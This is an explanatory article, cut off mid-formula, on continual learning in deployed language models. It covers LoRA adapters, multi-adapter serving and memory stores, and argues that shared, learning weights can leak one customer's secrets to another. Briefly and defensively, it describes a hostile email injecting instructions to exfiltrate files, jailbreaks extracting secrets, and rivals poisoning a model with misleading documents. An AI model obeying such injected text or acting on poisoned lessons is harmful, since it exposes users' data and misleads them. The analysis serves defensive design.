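# Continual learning in deployed language models and the risks of shared weights

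## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

Continual learning means repeatedly updating a model with new data, without training it again from scratch. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not learn this way. A company trains, tests, and releases a model, then uses it unchanged to answer requests until a successor replaces it. Several laboratories are trying to change this. Their success would create a problem of secrecy and trust, because one copy of a model usually serves many customers at once.

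### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. The procedure cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies these lists by the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every possible next token, and different weights give different probabilities. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again.

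Training sets a model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and the training program adjusts them little by little until useful behaviour appears. At each step, the program compares the model's predictions with the real text, computes a penalty for the errors (the loss), and shifts the weights to reduce that penalty. The first and longest stage, pretraining, runs through trillions of tokens. Developers then do further rounds of training before release, for instance with human ratings of the model's answers.

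Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, starting from a model that already works and using a smaller set of data, such as a law firm's old contracts. It can change all the weights, or leave them alone and train a small set of extra weights beside them, called an adapter. The usual method for training an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. From here on, "update" means any training step or run that changes the weights of a model already in use.

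### What a prompt holds, and for how long

The prompt is everything the model receives with a request, including the question, the conversation so far, attached files and the provider's instructions. Its maximum length is called the context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book. Some models now accept a million tokens or more.

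Language models can quickly learn patterns from a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a new list of houses with their floor areas and prices, and the last price left blank, a model will fill in a sensible estimate. This doesn't change the model's weights. If an employee tells a chatbot on Monday that a merger has the code name Heron, the weights will be the same on Tuesday, and a new conversation won't include the code name. Pressing the thumbs-up button doesn't change the weights either.

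Chatbots appear to remember their users, which confuses people. Transformer explains that the provider keeps notes from earlier chats in a separate database, and the system looks them up when they seem relevant. The notes enter the prompt like any other text. They are stored outside the weights, and normally only one user's conversations draw on them.

### Why many users share one copy

Suppose a lawyer, a nurse and a student each send a question at the same moment. Inside one layer, the model represents each person's current token as a row of, say, 4,096 numbers. The server stacks the three rows into a table and multiplies it by a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers. The result is three new rows, one per person. The lawyer's row depends only on the lawyer's text, so no information passes from one customer to another.

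This is batching, and it is a large part of why these services are affordable. Fetching those 16.8 million weights from memory is slow, and with batching the processor fetches them only once for the whole stack. Real stacks are much taller than three. If each of the three customers had a full private set of weights, the server would have to store three matrices and fetch each one separately to do the same work.

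### Sample efficiency and forgetting

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from each example. In the extreme case, one-shot learning, a single example is enough. Training has poor sample efficiency. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the puzzle that models need trillions of tokens in pretraining, though no human sees trillions of words. Yet once trained, the same models adapt quickly to whatever is in the context window, but they don't retain what they learn there. Much of the research on continual learning tries to make learning both fast and lasting.

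The other obstacle is forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later updates. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* describes a small 1989 experiment in which researchers taught a neural network the addition facts involving one, then those involving two. After the second round of training, its answers to the first set became much worse. The same connections stored both sets, and nothing in the second round protected the first. Preventing all change would avoid forgetting but also prevent learning, so every method has to balance the two.

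Google researchers Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, treat not forgetting as part of continual learning. Forgetting can affect a model's behavior as well as its knowledge of facts. A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that updates could erode that habit too.

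### Why people want it, and what products do now

The slides of the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), from a conference on lifelong learning, give three motives for continual learning: fitting a model to a particular person or job, keeping up with a changing world, and avoiding the cost of retraining from scratch. Businesses mostly care about the first. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the models companies use still don't learn continuously from how an organisation works, so staff must guide them repeatedly, like new employees. The article also cites a McKinsey survey in which 80 per cent of executives said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent saw any gain in their organisation's earnings. That gap could have many causes, and the article's main sources are founders selling a remedy. Even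 that remedy leaves the large general model unchanged. Devotion's own model learns a client's procedures inside the client's systems and rewrites prompts before they reach the general model.

The large laboratories have made the most progress with notes. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic published research on what it calls dreaming, and Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the tests. Claude played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. In one run it had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, so it fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. The researchers then let it review its notes between sessions and compare them with the verbatim log. It found and corrected the error, then got through the mountain and reached the next city in just under 2,000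 steps. This is one episode in one game, but it shows that a model's behaviour can improve from experience through an edited text file.

Google also uses the term "dreaming", for a different method. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) argue that existing models cannot move what they learn in context into long-term storage in their weights. Their model periodically stops taking input, trains what it has recently learned into fresh weights, and then practises on examples it generates, which is the dreaming step. Google presented the work on its research blog on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* corrects the social media claim that the model improves itself unsupervised, explaining that the architecture is fixed, people set the training rules, and the method is research that has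 not shipped.

The coding company Cursor is one exception. It trains its Composer model on how developers respond to it, and has released new weights as often as every five hours. But as of December 2026, the best-known chatbots still store "memory" as text outside the weights. Some writers would count this as an early form of continual learning. Here the term covers only updates to weights, because the danger described below comes from those updates.

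### Whether it is a bottleneck

In June 2025 Patel wrote that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" which nobody would solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it mattered. Patel argues that a new employee is of little use for the first months and then becomes valuable by learning on the job. Amodei doubts this argument. He told Patel there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that broad pretraining and long context windows would get "most of the way there without it". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the products described above do not support his prediction.

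The two men's disagreement becomes more specific when they discuss software. Amodei said that Anthropic has engineers who no longer write code themselves, and that few users complain that the model hasn't been at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is a special case, since a codebase is a written record of nearly everything a newcomer needs. Amodei said this supported his view, because the model reads in minutes what a new hire needs six months to absorb. They may both be right. When work is fully documented, a long prompt can substitute for experience. But the knowledge that Tech.eu describes as missing is known only to a few experts and has never been written down.

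Someone who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day would go through 15 million tokens in 500 days, far more than a million-token context window can hold. Amodei calls longer windows an engineering problem, mainly of storing each conversation's intermediate results in the processors' memory. Patel objected that users already report worse answers as contexts grow, which Amodei attributed to training models on shorter texts than they are later given. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further than Amodei and argues that context plus good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It starts from the premise that training the weights on a day's worth of new data tends to cause either forgetting or a change too small to be useful. If that stays true, providers will have little reason to update shared weights from single conversations.

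### What goes wrong when a fast learner has many customers

Suppose someone finds a way to make weights learn a lot from a little data, and providers keep serving everyone from one copy. To see what would change, we can start with the precaution that sensible companies take today.

A model may follow malicious instructions hidden in text it reads. For example, a hostile email may tell an assistant to send the user's files to a stranger. This can do damage only if the same context window combines all three of sensitive information, untrusted text, and some means of sending data out. An assistant that can't transmit anything can safely read confidential contracts alongside hostile emails, and the exposure ends when the conversation does.

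When a deployed model keeps learning and its users share the same weights, information can pass between context windows that used to be separate. Suppose a chemist at a drug company pastes an unpublished manufacturing route into the assistant and asks for help with one step. Her session contains no hostile text and no way to send data out, but the model learns from it. A week later, somebody at a rival firm asks the same model for a cheap way to make the compound, and the model's ordinary answer can reveal her route.

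The rival can also feed the model documents written to mislead it, such as a stream of plausible reports that a certain safety test is unnecessary. The drug company never sees those documents, only advice from a model that has learned from them.

So a careful customer would need to keep all secrets from such a model and never fully trust what it says. Withholding secrets isn't enough, because the company would still get its advice from a model its competitors have helped to teach.

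Training the model to keep confidences might be enough if such training held. But people can still find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its training was meant to prevent, and a secret in shared weights is exposed to everyone who can send a prompt. The danger is therefore greatest if models become able to learn quickly before they can robustly resist jailbreaks.

The argument needs three premises, and each can fail separately.

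- **Persistence.** If weights stay fixed, the chemist's session ends and nothing remains for the rival to ask about. This is the situation with most products today.
- **Sharing.** Claude's corrected Pokémon notes persist, but in a folder that belongs to one run. A planted falsehood in such notes could mislead their owner for months without reaching anyone else.
- **Sample efficiency.** If one mention among millions of conversations barely moves the weights, the chemist's secret probably won't surface. This protects her better than it protects against the rival, who can submit the same false report a thousand times.

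The third premise is a matter of degree. The more a model's behaviour changes in response to one customer's example, the more that behaviour can reveal about the example. User-level differential privacy, a mathematical limit on any one person's influence, makes this trade-off precise.

Sharing is the premise that engineers can most easily change. Giving every customer a full private model would end the leak but lose much of the benefit of batching. A better option is to keep the shared weights frozen and put everything learned from a customer into that customer's adapter. A server already holds private data for each conversation in the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model need not reprocess the whole text for every new token. LMSYS (2023), a group that builds software for running models, showed how similar the cache and an adapter are. In each layer, the cache is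 a table with one row per token of the conversation, and an adapter's weights form a table of the same width with as many rows as the adapter's rank, a size its designer picks. A 2,000-token conversation takes 2,000 rows, while an adapter matrix of rank 16 takes 16. For the 4,096-wide matrix in the batching example, the two small matrices in such an adapter together have 1/128 as many numbers as the original.

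According to a forum thread, *Does vLLM support concurrent decoding with multiple LoRA adapters in online inference?*, the widely used serving program vLLM can process requests with different adapters in one batch, provided the operator configures it to allow enough of them. Separate adapters take up memory and slow processing, but the server can still batch requests, and the chemist's route stays in weights that are never used for the rival's requests.

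It is less clear whether adapters can hold enough of what a model learns. Transformer's writer thinks they suit small changes but cannot turn a model into something very different. Others expect adapters to come close to full updates, and for that reason expect the first products sold as continual learning to use them. Providers also have a commercial reason to pool what their models learn from different customers. Patel listed among the advantages of AI workers that each copy can share what all the others have learned. A provider that keeps each customer's lessons in a separate adapter gives up that advantage, and a competitor that pools its customers' lessons may have the better model.

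## Choosing where new information is stored

The operator of a learning model has to decide where to store each new piece of information. That choice largely determines who else can access the information and whether anyone can remove it later. The operator can keep it as text, either in the prompt or in an external store such as the database of notes behind a chatbot's "memory". The operator can also store it in an adapter that lasts for a single session, in a persistent adapter that belongs to one user or customer, or in the shared weights.

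| Where it goes | What it can learn | What it costs | Who is exposed to whom | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or external store | Facts, rules and instructions that someone can write down | A search, and extra tokens on every request | Nobody, if each user has a separate store; all readers of a pooled store | Erase the entry |
| Adapter for one session | The material of that session, including habits that are hard to put into words | Training while the user waits | Nobody outside the session | Discard the adapter when the session ends |
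| Adapter for one user or customer | Preferences, skills and a moderate number of facts | Tens of megabytes each, and slower batches | Only people who share the adapter | Erase the file; removing one fact means rebuilding the adapter without it |
| Shared weights | Whatever training can teach, from everyone's data | A training run and a new round of testing, but nothing extra per request | Every user to every other user | Restore earlier weights and train again; removing single facts is unreliable |

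An adapter for a whole customer still has the sharing problem, on a smaller scale. If a drug company's 5,000 employees use one adapter, a chemist's manufacturing route stays inside the company, but a trainee may be able to extract something the head of personnel typed. A company that restricts information between its employees needs a separate adapter for each department or person.

### Learning with frozen weights

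Most deployed agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) store what they learn as text, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Storing it in the weights is less practical because each new fact needs more training, nobody can locate a particular fact such as a user's birthday, and methods for removing one are immature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, adds that editing the weights leaves no record of the replaced fact, so an operator cannot restore it.

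*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much an agent can learn this way. In 97 simulated conversations with bank customers, the agent must find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and a program checks whether the bank's database ends up correct. The agent tried every task four times. With document search alone, the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts. When it also wrote itself a lesson after each conversation, knowing only whether it had succeeded, it succeeded in 10.3 per cent. When it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded in 17.0 per cent and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved with search alone. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections. On the first attempt, before any lessons had been stored, the versions did about equally well,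 so the gains very likely came from the stored lessons.

All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition once. The agent met the same situations four times and always received accurate feedback, which real customers would not supply. The result is therefore evidence about recurring problems with a clear right answer.

Text can also remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced. When Mistral Large read the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, it succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts, more than with its own store. An adapter fits only one set of base weights, so a provider that replaces its model has to make every adapter again.

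Freezing the weights does not alone prevent one user's information from reaching another. The memory system in Tablan's test shares each lesson with every agent connected to the same memory, across users, unless the operator divides the memory into separate domains. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak, in which searches of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Separating the stores, filtering by owner, and checking the ownership of returned text each blocked the leak. These remedies work because a text entry can be labeled with its owner, unlike a number in a weight matrix.

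Some designs share only part of the store. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes separating reusable experience, which all users' agents may read, from personal preferences, which stay private. Its ethics statement calls for consent and for safeguards against unintended sharing. The chemist would especially need those safeguards, because her route is the kind of experience a rival could reuse.

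A frozen model can suffer from interference too. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds and stored the skills it learned. Retrieving only the skills learned from the same family of tasks raised its average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger test with 27 random task orders, this method beat an agent that never learned by 0.055 and an agent with a single memory shared by all tasks by 0.063, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no learning.

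### How a LoRA adapter works

Some lessons are hard to write down, such as a firm's way of drafting contracts, and every stored instruction uses up context when the system retrieves it. Training an adapter avoids both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They froze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and added a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

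$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Before training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds only zeros, so the correction is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

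Take the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the batching example, again with an adapter of rank 16. When a token's 4,096 numbers arrive, $A$ squeezes them into 16, and $B$ expands these into 4,096 small corrections, which the server adds to the output of $W_0$. The adapter can therefore react to only 16 features of the input at each matrix, and it needs few weights to do so:

- The adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million.
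- A model with 36 layers and seven such matrices in each has 252 matrices, so a full adapter has about 33 million weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, that is 66 MB.
- A thousand active users need 66 GB of adapters, plus one 16 GB copy of a model with 8 billion weights. A thousand full copies would take 16 TB.

The 66 MB figure is approximate because real matrices are not all square. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.21 GB for a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3 8B, which scales to about 53 MB at rank 16.

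Adapters take up much more space in mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative sub-networks (experts) in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. An adapter needs a pair of matrices for every expert. Chen and colleagues put a rank-64 adapter for one Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and 128 experts at 6.18 GB, a tenth of the model's size. A thousand of those would take more than 6 TB. Using a lower rank for each expert makes the adapter smaller. In the experiments for *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers divided the rank by the number of experts active at once, which was eight. Dividing the rank by eight would shrink the 6.18 GB adapter to under 1 GB.

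### Serving many adapters at once

A server can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and store the sum. Hu and colleagues point out that the merged model then runs as fast as the original. But merged weights contain only one adapter, so the server can't batch requests from customers with different adapters. To allow batching, servers leave the adapters separate. The lawyer's, nurse's and student's rows go through $W_0$ together. Each row also goes through its owner's $A$ and $B$, and the server adds the two results. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the extra computation arises because the personal corrections cannot join the one large shared multiplication.

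*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of adapters in a batch affects speed, using 256 requests on the model Mistral-7B. Each step took 35.7 milliseconds with 8 different adapters and 80.0 milliseconds with 128, or two requests per adapter. Much of the waste came from the serving program, which reserved processor time for 256 rows per adapter even when an adapter had only two. Reserving time only for the real number of rows cut the time spent on adapters by 28.6 per cent. *LoRazor* also switched some adapters off partway through an answer. With both changes, the system handled up to three times as many requests as standard vLLM, but accuracy fell by 2.9 per cent in relative terms.

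Memory can be a harder limit than speed. If a user's adapter is not already on the processor, the request has to wait for space. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each for the model Mixtral 8x7B. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory at once, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for a first token, when the target was 0.25 seconds. Moving the adapters to a separate server shared by all copies of the model let the system handle about three times as many requests within its time limits. Smaller models are easier to serve. *Scute* (2026) reports that one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, served adapters for 64 to 1,024 synthetic customers on Llama-3.1-8B.

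Operators also have reason to give every user's adapter the same rank, because *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) shows that requests with small adapters slow down when they share a server with large ones. Private adapters can more than double the time per token in a crowded batch, but they still take far fewer resources to serve than private models.

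### How much fits in an adapter

Whether an adapter can store enough new information depends mostly on how much data it is trained on. Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized training sets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. On larger sets, low-rank adapters kept up at first but fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, but Thinking Machines got much better results by adapting the other large matrices in each layer.

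In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each attempt, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to how little information the scores provide relative to the adapter's size. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits if every attempt is scored right or wrong, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. Learning from text provides far more information. At one or two bits per token, the 15 million tokens that a person might read and write in 500 days contain 15 to 30 million bits, close to the 33 million weights of the rank-16 adapter above. This crude estimate suggests that one person's adapter could last a year or more before it needed a higher rank.

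An adapter for a single session needs to store even less. Like other rapidly updated adapters, it is appealing because the behaviour persists after the text that taught it has left the prompt (*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, 2026). In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) specialised further by training a model on one very hard programming question at a time. The model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as simple repeated sampling needed. If the operator discards such weights after the session, other users cannot extract anything from them, but a hostile document can still corrupt the rest of the session.

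### Generating an adapter in one pass

Training a separate adapter for each user, and retraining it whenever the user's habits change, takes a lot of computation. *WASP* (Xie, Liao et al., 2026) replaces this training with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork is trained in advance on many people's histories. For each user, the system keeps a fixed-size block of numbers called the state. When new interactions arrive, the hypernetwork uses them and the state to produce an updated state and a new $A$ and $B$ in a single pass. A learned gate controls how much of the old state is kept. To save computation, the system makes this update only when the current adapter has predicted the user's recent responses worse than the unpersonalised model by a set margin.

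The state takes 8.7 MB per user, however long the history grows. With a history of 20,000 tokens, fine-tuning a separate adapter took over 100 times as much computation per update as WASP. On classification tasks, such as predicting which tag a user would give a film, WASP was right 74.2 per cent of the time, against 62.5 per cent for a model with the user's whole history in its prompt and 55.7 per cent for one without personalisation. WASP improved writing much less. The overlap between generated text and what the user wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.370 with WASP and 0.360 without personalisation. On Amazon reviews in date order, the updated adapters scored 0.3357, barely above the 0.3351 of an earlier hypernetwork that built one adapter and never changed it.

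Privacy in this design depends on keeping the shared hypernetwork fixed. Xie and colleagues froze it after training, so a new user's data changes only that user's state. If a provider kept training it on customers' conversations, one customer's information could again leak to others. Deleting a whole user only requires erasing their state, but deleting one disclosure that the user regrets would require rebuilding the state from the remaining history. Xie and colleagues tested preferences that recur in a user's behaviour and left cues buried in unrelated conversation to future work, so it is unclear whether a generated adapter could hold a fact that the user mentioned only once.

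### Eight methods and four kinds of change

The best place for new information also depends on how the world is changing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compares eight methods on one open model, Qwen3-8B. The methods fall into four families:

- GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the prompt. ACE maintains a written playbook that goes into the prompt.
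- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, also pulls the model towards the answers it gave before the current stage.
- GRPO is reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. The comparison's "SDPO" trains on pairs of better and worse answers.
- Cartridges freezes the model and trains a detachable KV cache. In-place TTT changes some weights for each input and then resets them.

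The learner goes through $K$ stages in order. After each stage, the researchers test it on all of them. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, with $R_{0,j}$ the accuracy of the untouched model. Two averages summarise the results:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}) \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k}-R_{0,k})$$

Backward transfer (BWT) is the change in accuracy on a stage between when the model finishes learning it and the end of the sequence, averaged over the earlier stages. A negative value means forgetting. If accuracy on stage 1 falls from 60 to 45 per cent by the end of stage 3, and accuracy on stage 2 falls from 70 to 65, backward transfer is minus 10 points. Forward transfer (FWT) measures whether earlier stages helped with a stage the model has not yet trained on.

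When the stages were unrelated subjects, stability mattered most. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance and then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved on finance by almost 40 per cent but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only SDFT ended with all three scores at or above those of the untouched model. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed flat or got worse.

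The methods ranked differently on changed facts. The researchers took four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and trained on 500 changed facts per stage. They also tested 50 facts that had not changed. GEPA picked up the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved modestly on the new facts without that damage. However, many of the changes were only formatting edits. On a cleaned version of the test, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the final set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model. The apparent damage from SDFT was therefore largely due to bad test data, and the advantage of reinforcement learning is small.

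The task for slow, noisy trends was to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. Training went through 2015 to 2020 in order. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent, while GRPO and both prompt methods got worse. Near the end of the sequence, only one future year remains, with 50 test reports, so chance could easily move a score by 7 points.

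In the last test, an agent carried out chains of actions in a web application, where each step depended on the one before. ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40 per cent. That fine-tuning used a rank-32 LoRA adapter, whereas the SFT runs in the other tests changed all the weights.

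The label "SDPO" is misleading. The comparison describes it as sequential DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, but cites Hübotter and colleagues, whose SDPO stands for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In their method, the model attempts a question, receives feedback such as an error message, and trains towards the predictions it makes when that feedback is in its prompt. This uses no preference pairs, so the comparison's "SDPO" results are not evidence about their method. The comparison's SDFT also differs from the original, in which the teacher is the model with a worked example in its prompt.

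The comparison supports matching the method to the kind of change, but is weaker evidence on where to store new information. The weight-training methods had only about 16 training steps per stage, and most test sets had between 50 and 128 questions. Neither GEPA nor ACE searches a store of separate entries, so their forgetting is not evidence against the kind of memory Tablan and colleagues used. The code-repair experiment suggests that keeping entries separate prevents much of this forgetting.

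Many practical systems store new information as text and move only stable, well-tested lessons into the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists open questions for designers of such systems, including when to move a lesson and which copy to follow when two conflict. If a company changes its refund policy, for example, an administrator can correct the written rule in a minute, but an adapter trained on last year's conversations will still bias the model towards the old one.

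## Teaching a model from few examples

An operator who decides to store a lesson in a model's weights often has very little training data. A company may announce a change only once, or a user may correct a mistake in a single line. Ordinary fine-tuning works poorly with so little data. Better methods either generate more training text from the same source or draw more information from each example.

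### What a single sentence teaches

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on an invented fact, "On 1 October 2026, Halden Pumps moved repairs of its K40 pump from Leeds to Rotterdam." Ordinary fine-tuning shifts the weights to make each token of this sentence more probable after the tokens before it. After a few repetitions, the model will complete "On 1 October 2026, Halden Pumps moved" almost perfectly. But customers will ask where to send a broken K40, and the text before the answer will then differ from anything in the training sentence. Some of the learning may carry over, because similar texts use many of the same weights, but the loss only measures how well the model predicts the training sentence.

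In two studies, fine-tuning a model on short texts taught it little of their content. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on short Wikipedia passages, then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. The original model got 32.7 per cent right because it already knew some of the material, and fine-tuning raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoided this prior knowledge by using nine articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The original model answered no questions correctly. After training on the raw articles, at the best of several settings that included up to eight passes over the text, it answered 9 per cent of questions fully correctly. It scored 7 per cent on indirect questions,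 such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

### From one sentence to a training set

One remedy is to have a language model write many texts that contain the same fact in different words and a different order. From the Halden sentence it might produce:

- **Restatements:** "K40 pumps now go to Rotterdam for repair."
- **Implications:** "A British customer with a broken K40 must send it to the Netherlands."
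- **Questions with answers:** "Since when has Rotterdam handled K40 repairs? Since 1 October 2026."

Thirty such lines put "Rotterdam" after many different openings, and some put "K40" after "Rotterdam". The implications also connect the new fact to things the model already knows, such as which country Rotterdam is in. But the generator can write plausible implications that the source doesn't support, such as "Halden has closed its Leeds site". After training, the model would repeat that claim as confidently as the rest, so someone has to check the generated lines against the source.

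The operator then needs test questions that are not in the training lines. Suppose the model already knows that Halden repairs another pump, the K60, in Leeds.

| Test question | Right answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| My K40 has broken. Which city do I send it to? | Rotterdam | The model learned the training lines, but can't use the fact |
| What does Halden do in Rotterdam? | Repairs the K40 | It learned the link in one direction only |
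| Will my K40 cross a border on its way from York to the workshop? | Yes | It can't combine the fact with older knowledge |
| Where did Halden repair the K40 in August 2026? | Leeds | The new fact erased the old one |
| Where does Halden repair the K60? | Leeds | The change spread to a neighbouring fact |

Training on generated text helps a great deal. When Zweiger's team added implications written by Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, its accuracy rose from 33.5 to 39.7 per cent. With implications from the stronger model GPT-4.1, it reached 46.3. Shenfeld's team had GPT-5 write 100 questions on each disaster article, each requiring several pieces of information. Fine-tuning on the questions and answers raised fully correct answers from 9 to 80 per cent, and the score on indirect questions from 7 to 80. The generated set was about five times as long as the articles, so volume may explain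 part of the gain. Repetition alone can't explain much, since repeated passes over the raw text had achieved little.

Expanding one example into many weakens a protection described earlier, that a single mention among millions of conversations barely changes the weights. If a provider turns the chemist's one message about her manufacturing route into thirty training examples, the model is much more likely to reveal her secret.

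### Letting the model write its own lessons

Zweiger and his colleagues went further and trained the model to write better training material. Their method, SEAL, has four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative sets of training lines, which the researchers call self-edits.
2. For each set, the program trains a separate LoRA adapter on those lines.
3. Each adapted copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
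4. The program picks the set whose copy scored highest, and fine-tunes the original model to write more material like it.

The adapted copies serve only to score the writing. After two rounds, each with 50 passages and five sets per passage, the model's own lines led to 47.0 per cent accuracy, slightly more than GPT-4.1's lines did. When the researchers trained on 200 passages in one run, SEAL reached 43.8 per cent, against 41.0 for the untrained model's writing and 39.4 for GPT-4.1's. In the published example, training led the model to write longer and more detailed lists. Asking for longer lists also raised accuracy, and training then added a similar gain.

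Qwen2.5-7B can answer questions about these passages when they are in its prompt, so even a score of 47 per cent means that training failed to store more than half of the answers in its weights.

A second experiment used visual puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. The self-edit was a choice of tools, such as rotating or flipping the examples, and of training settings, such as the size of each step. After the model learned to make these choices, its success rate rose from 20 per cent to 72.5 per cent, or 29 of 40 attempts on eight puzzles. The researchers had picked all eight puzzles because good settings could solve them.

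*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code a system uses to change itself, including the software around the model. SEAL restricts self-edits to training data and settings, which people can at least read before using them.

SEAL would be awkward to run on live conversations. Scoring one set of lines takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 sets in a round would take two to three hours if run one after another. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and users' messages don't come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write its own questions while it still has the text in its prompt. They also found that the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones.

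### Self-distillation with a demonstration

Self-distillation starts from the observation that a model usually does much better with the answer, or a good example, in its prompt. The prompted model becomes a teacher, and training makes the same model answer that way without the extra text. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. With the Halden fact, it works as follows:

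1. The student, which is the model with only the question in its prompt, writes an answer: "Halden repairs the K40 in Leeds."
2. The program builds the teacher's prompt from the question, the announcement, a worked answer, and an instruction to respond in its own words.
3. The teacher writes nothing. The program runs it over the student's answer and records, at each position, which next token the teacher would have considered likely.
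4. The program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, moving 1 to 5 per cent of the way at each step.

The gap between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $T(v)$ and the student gives it $P(v)$, the divergence is

$$D(T\,\|\,P)=\sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{P(v)}$$

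It is zero when the two agree, and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. The SDFT loss adds up this gap over the student's answer $y$ to a question $x$, where $c$ is the demonstration that only the teacher has and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights:

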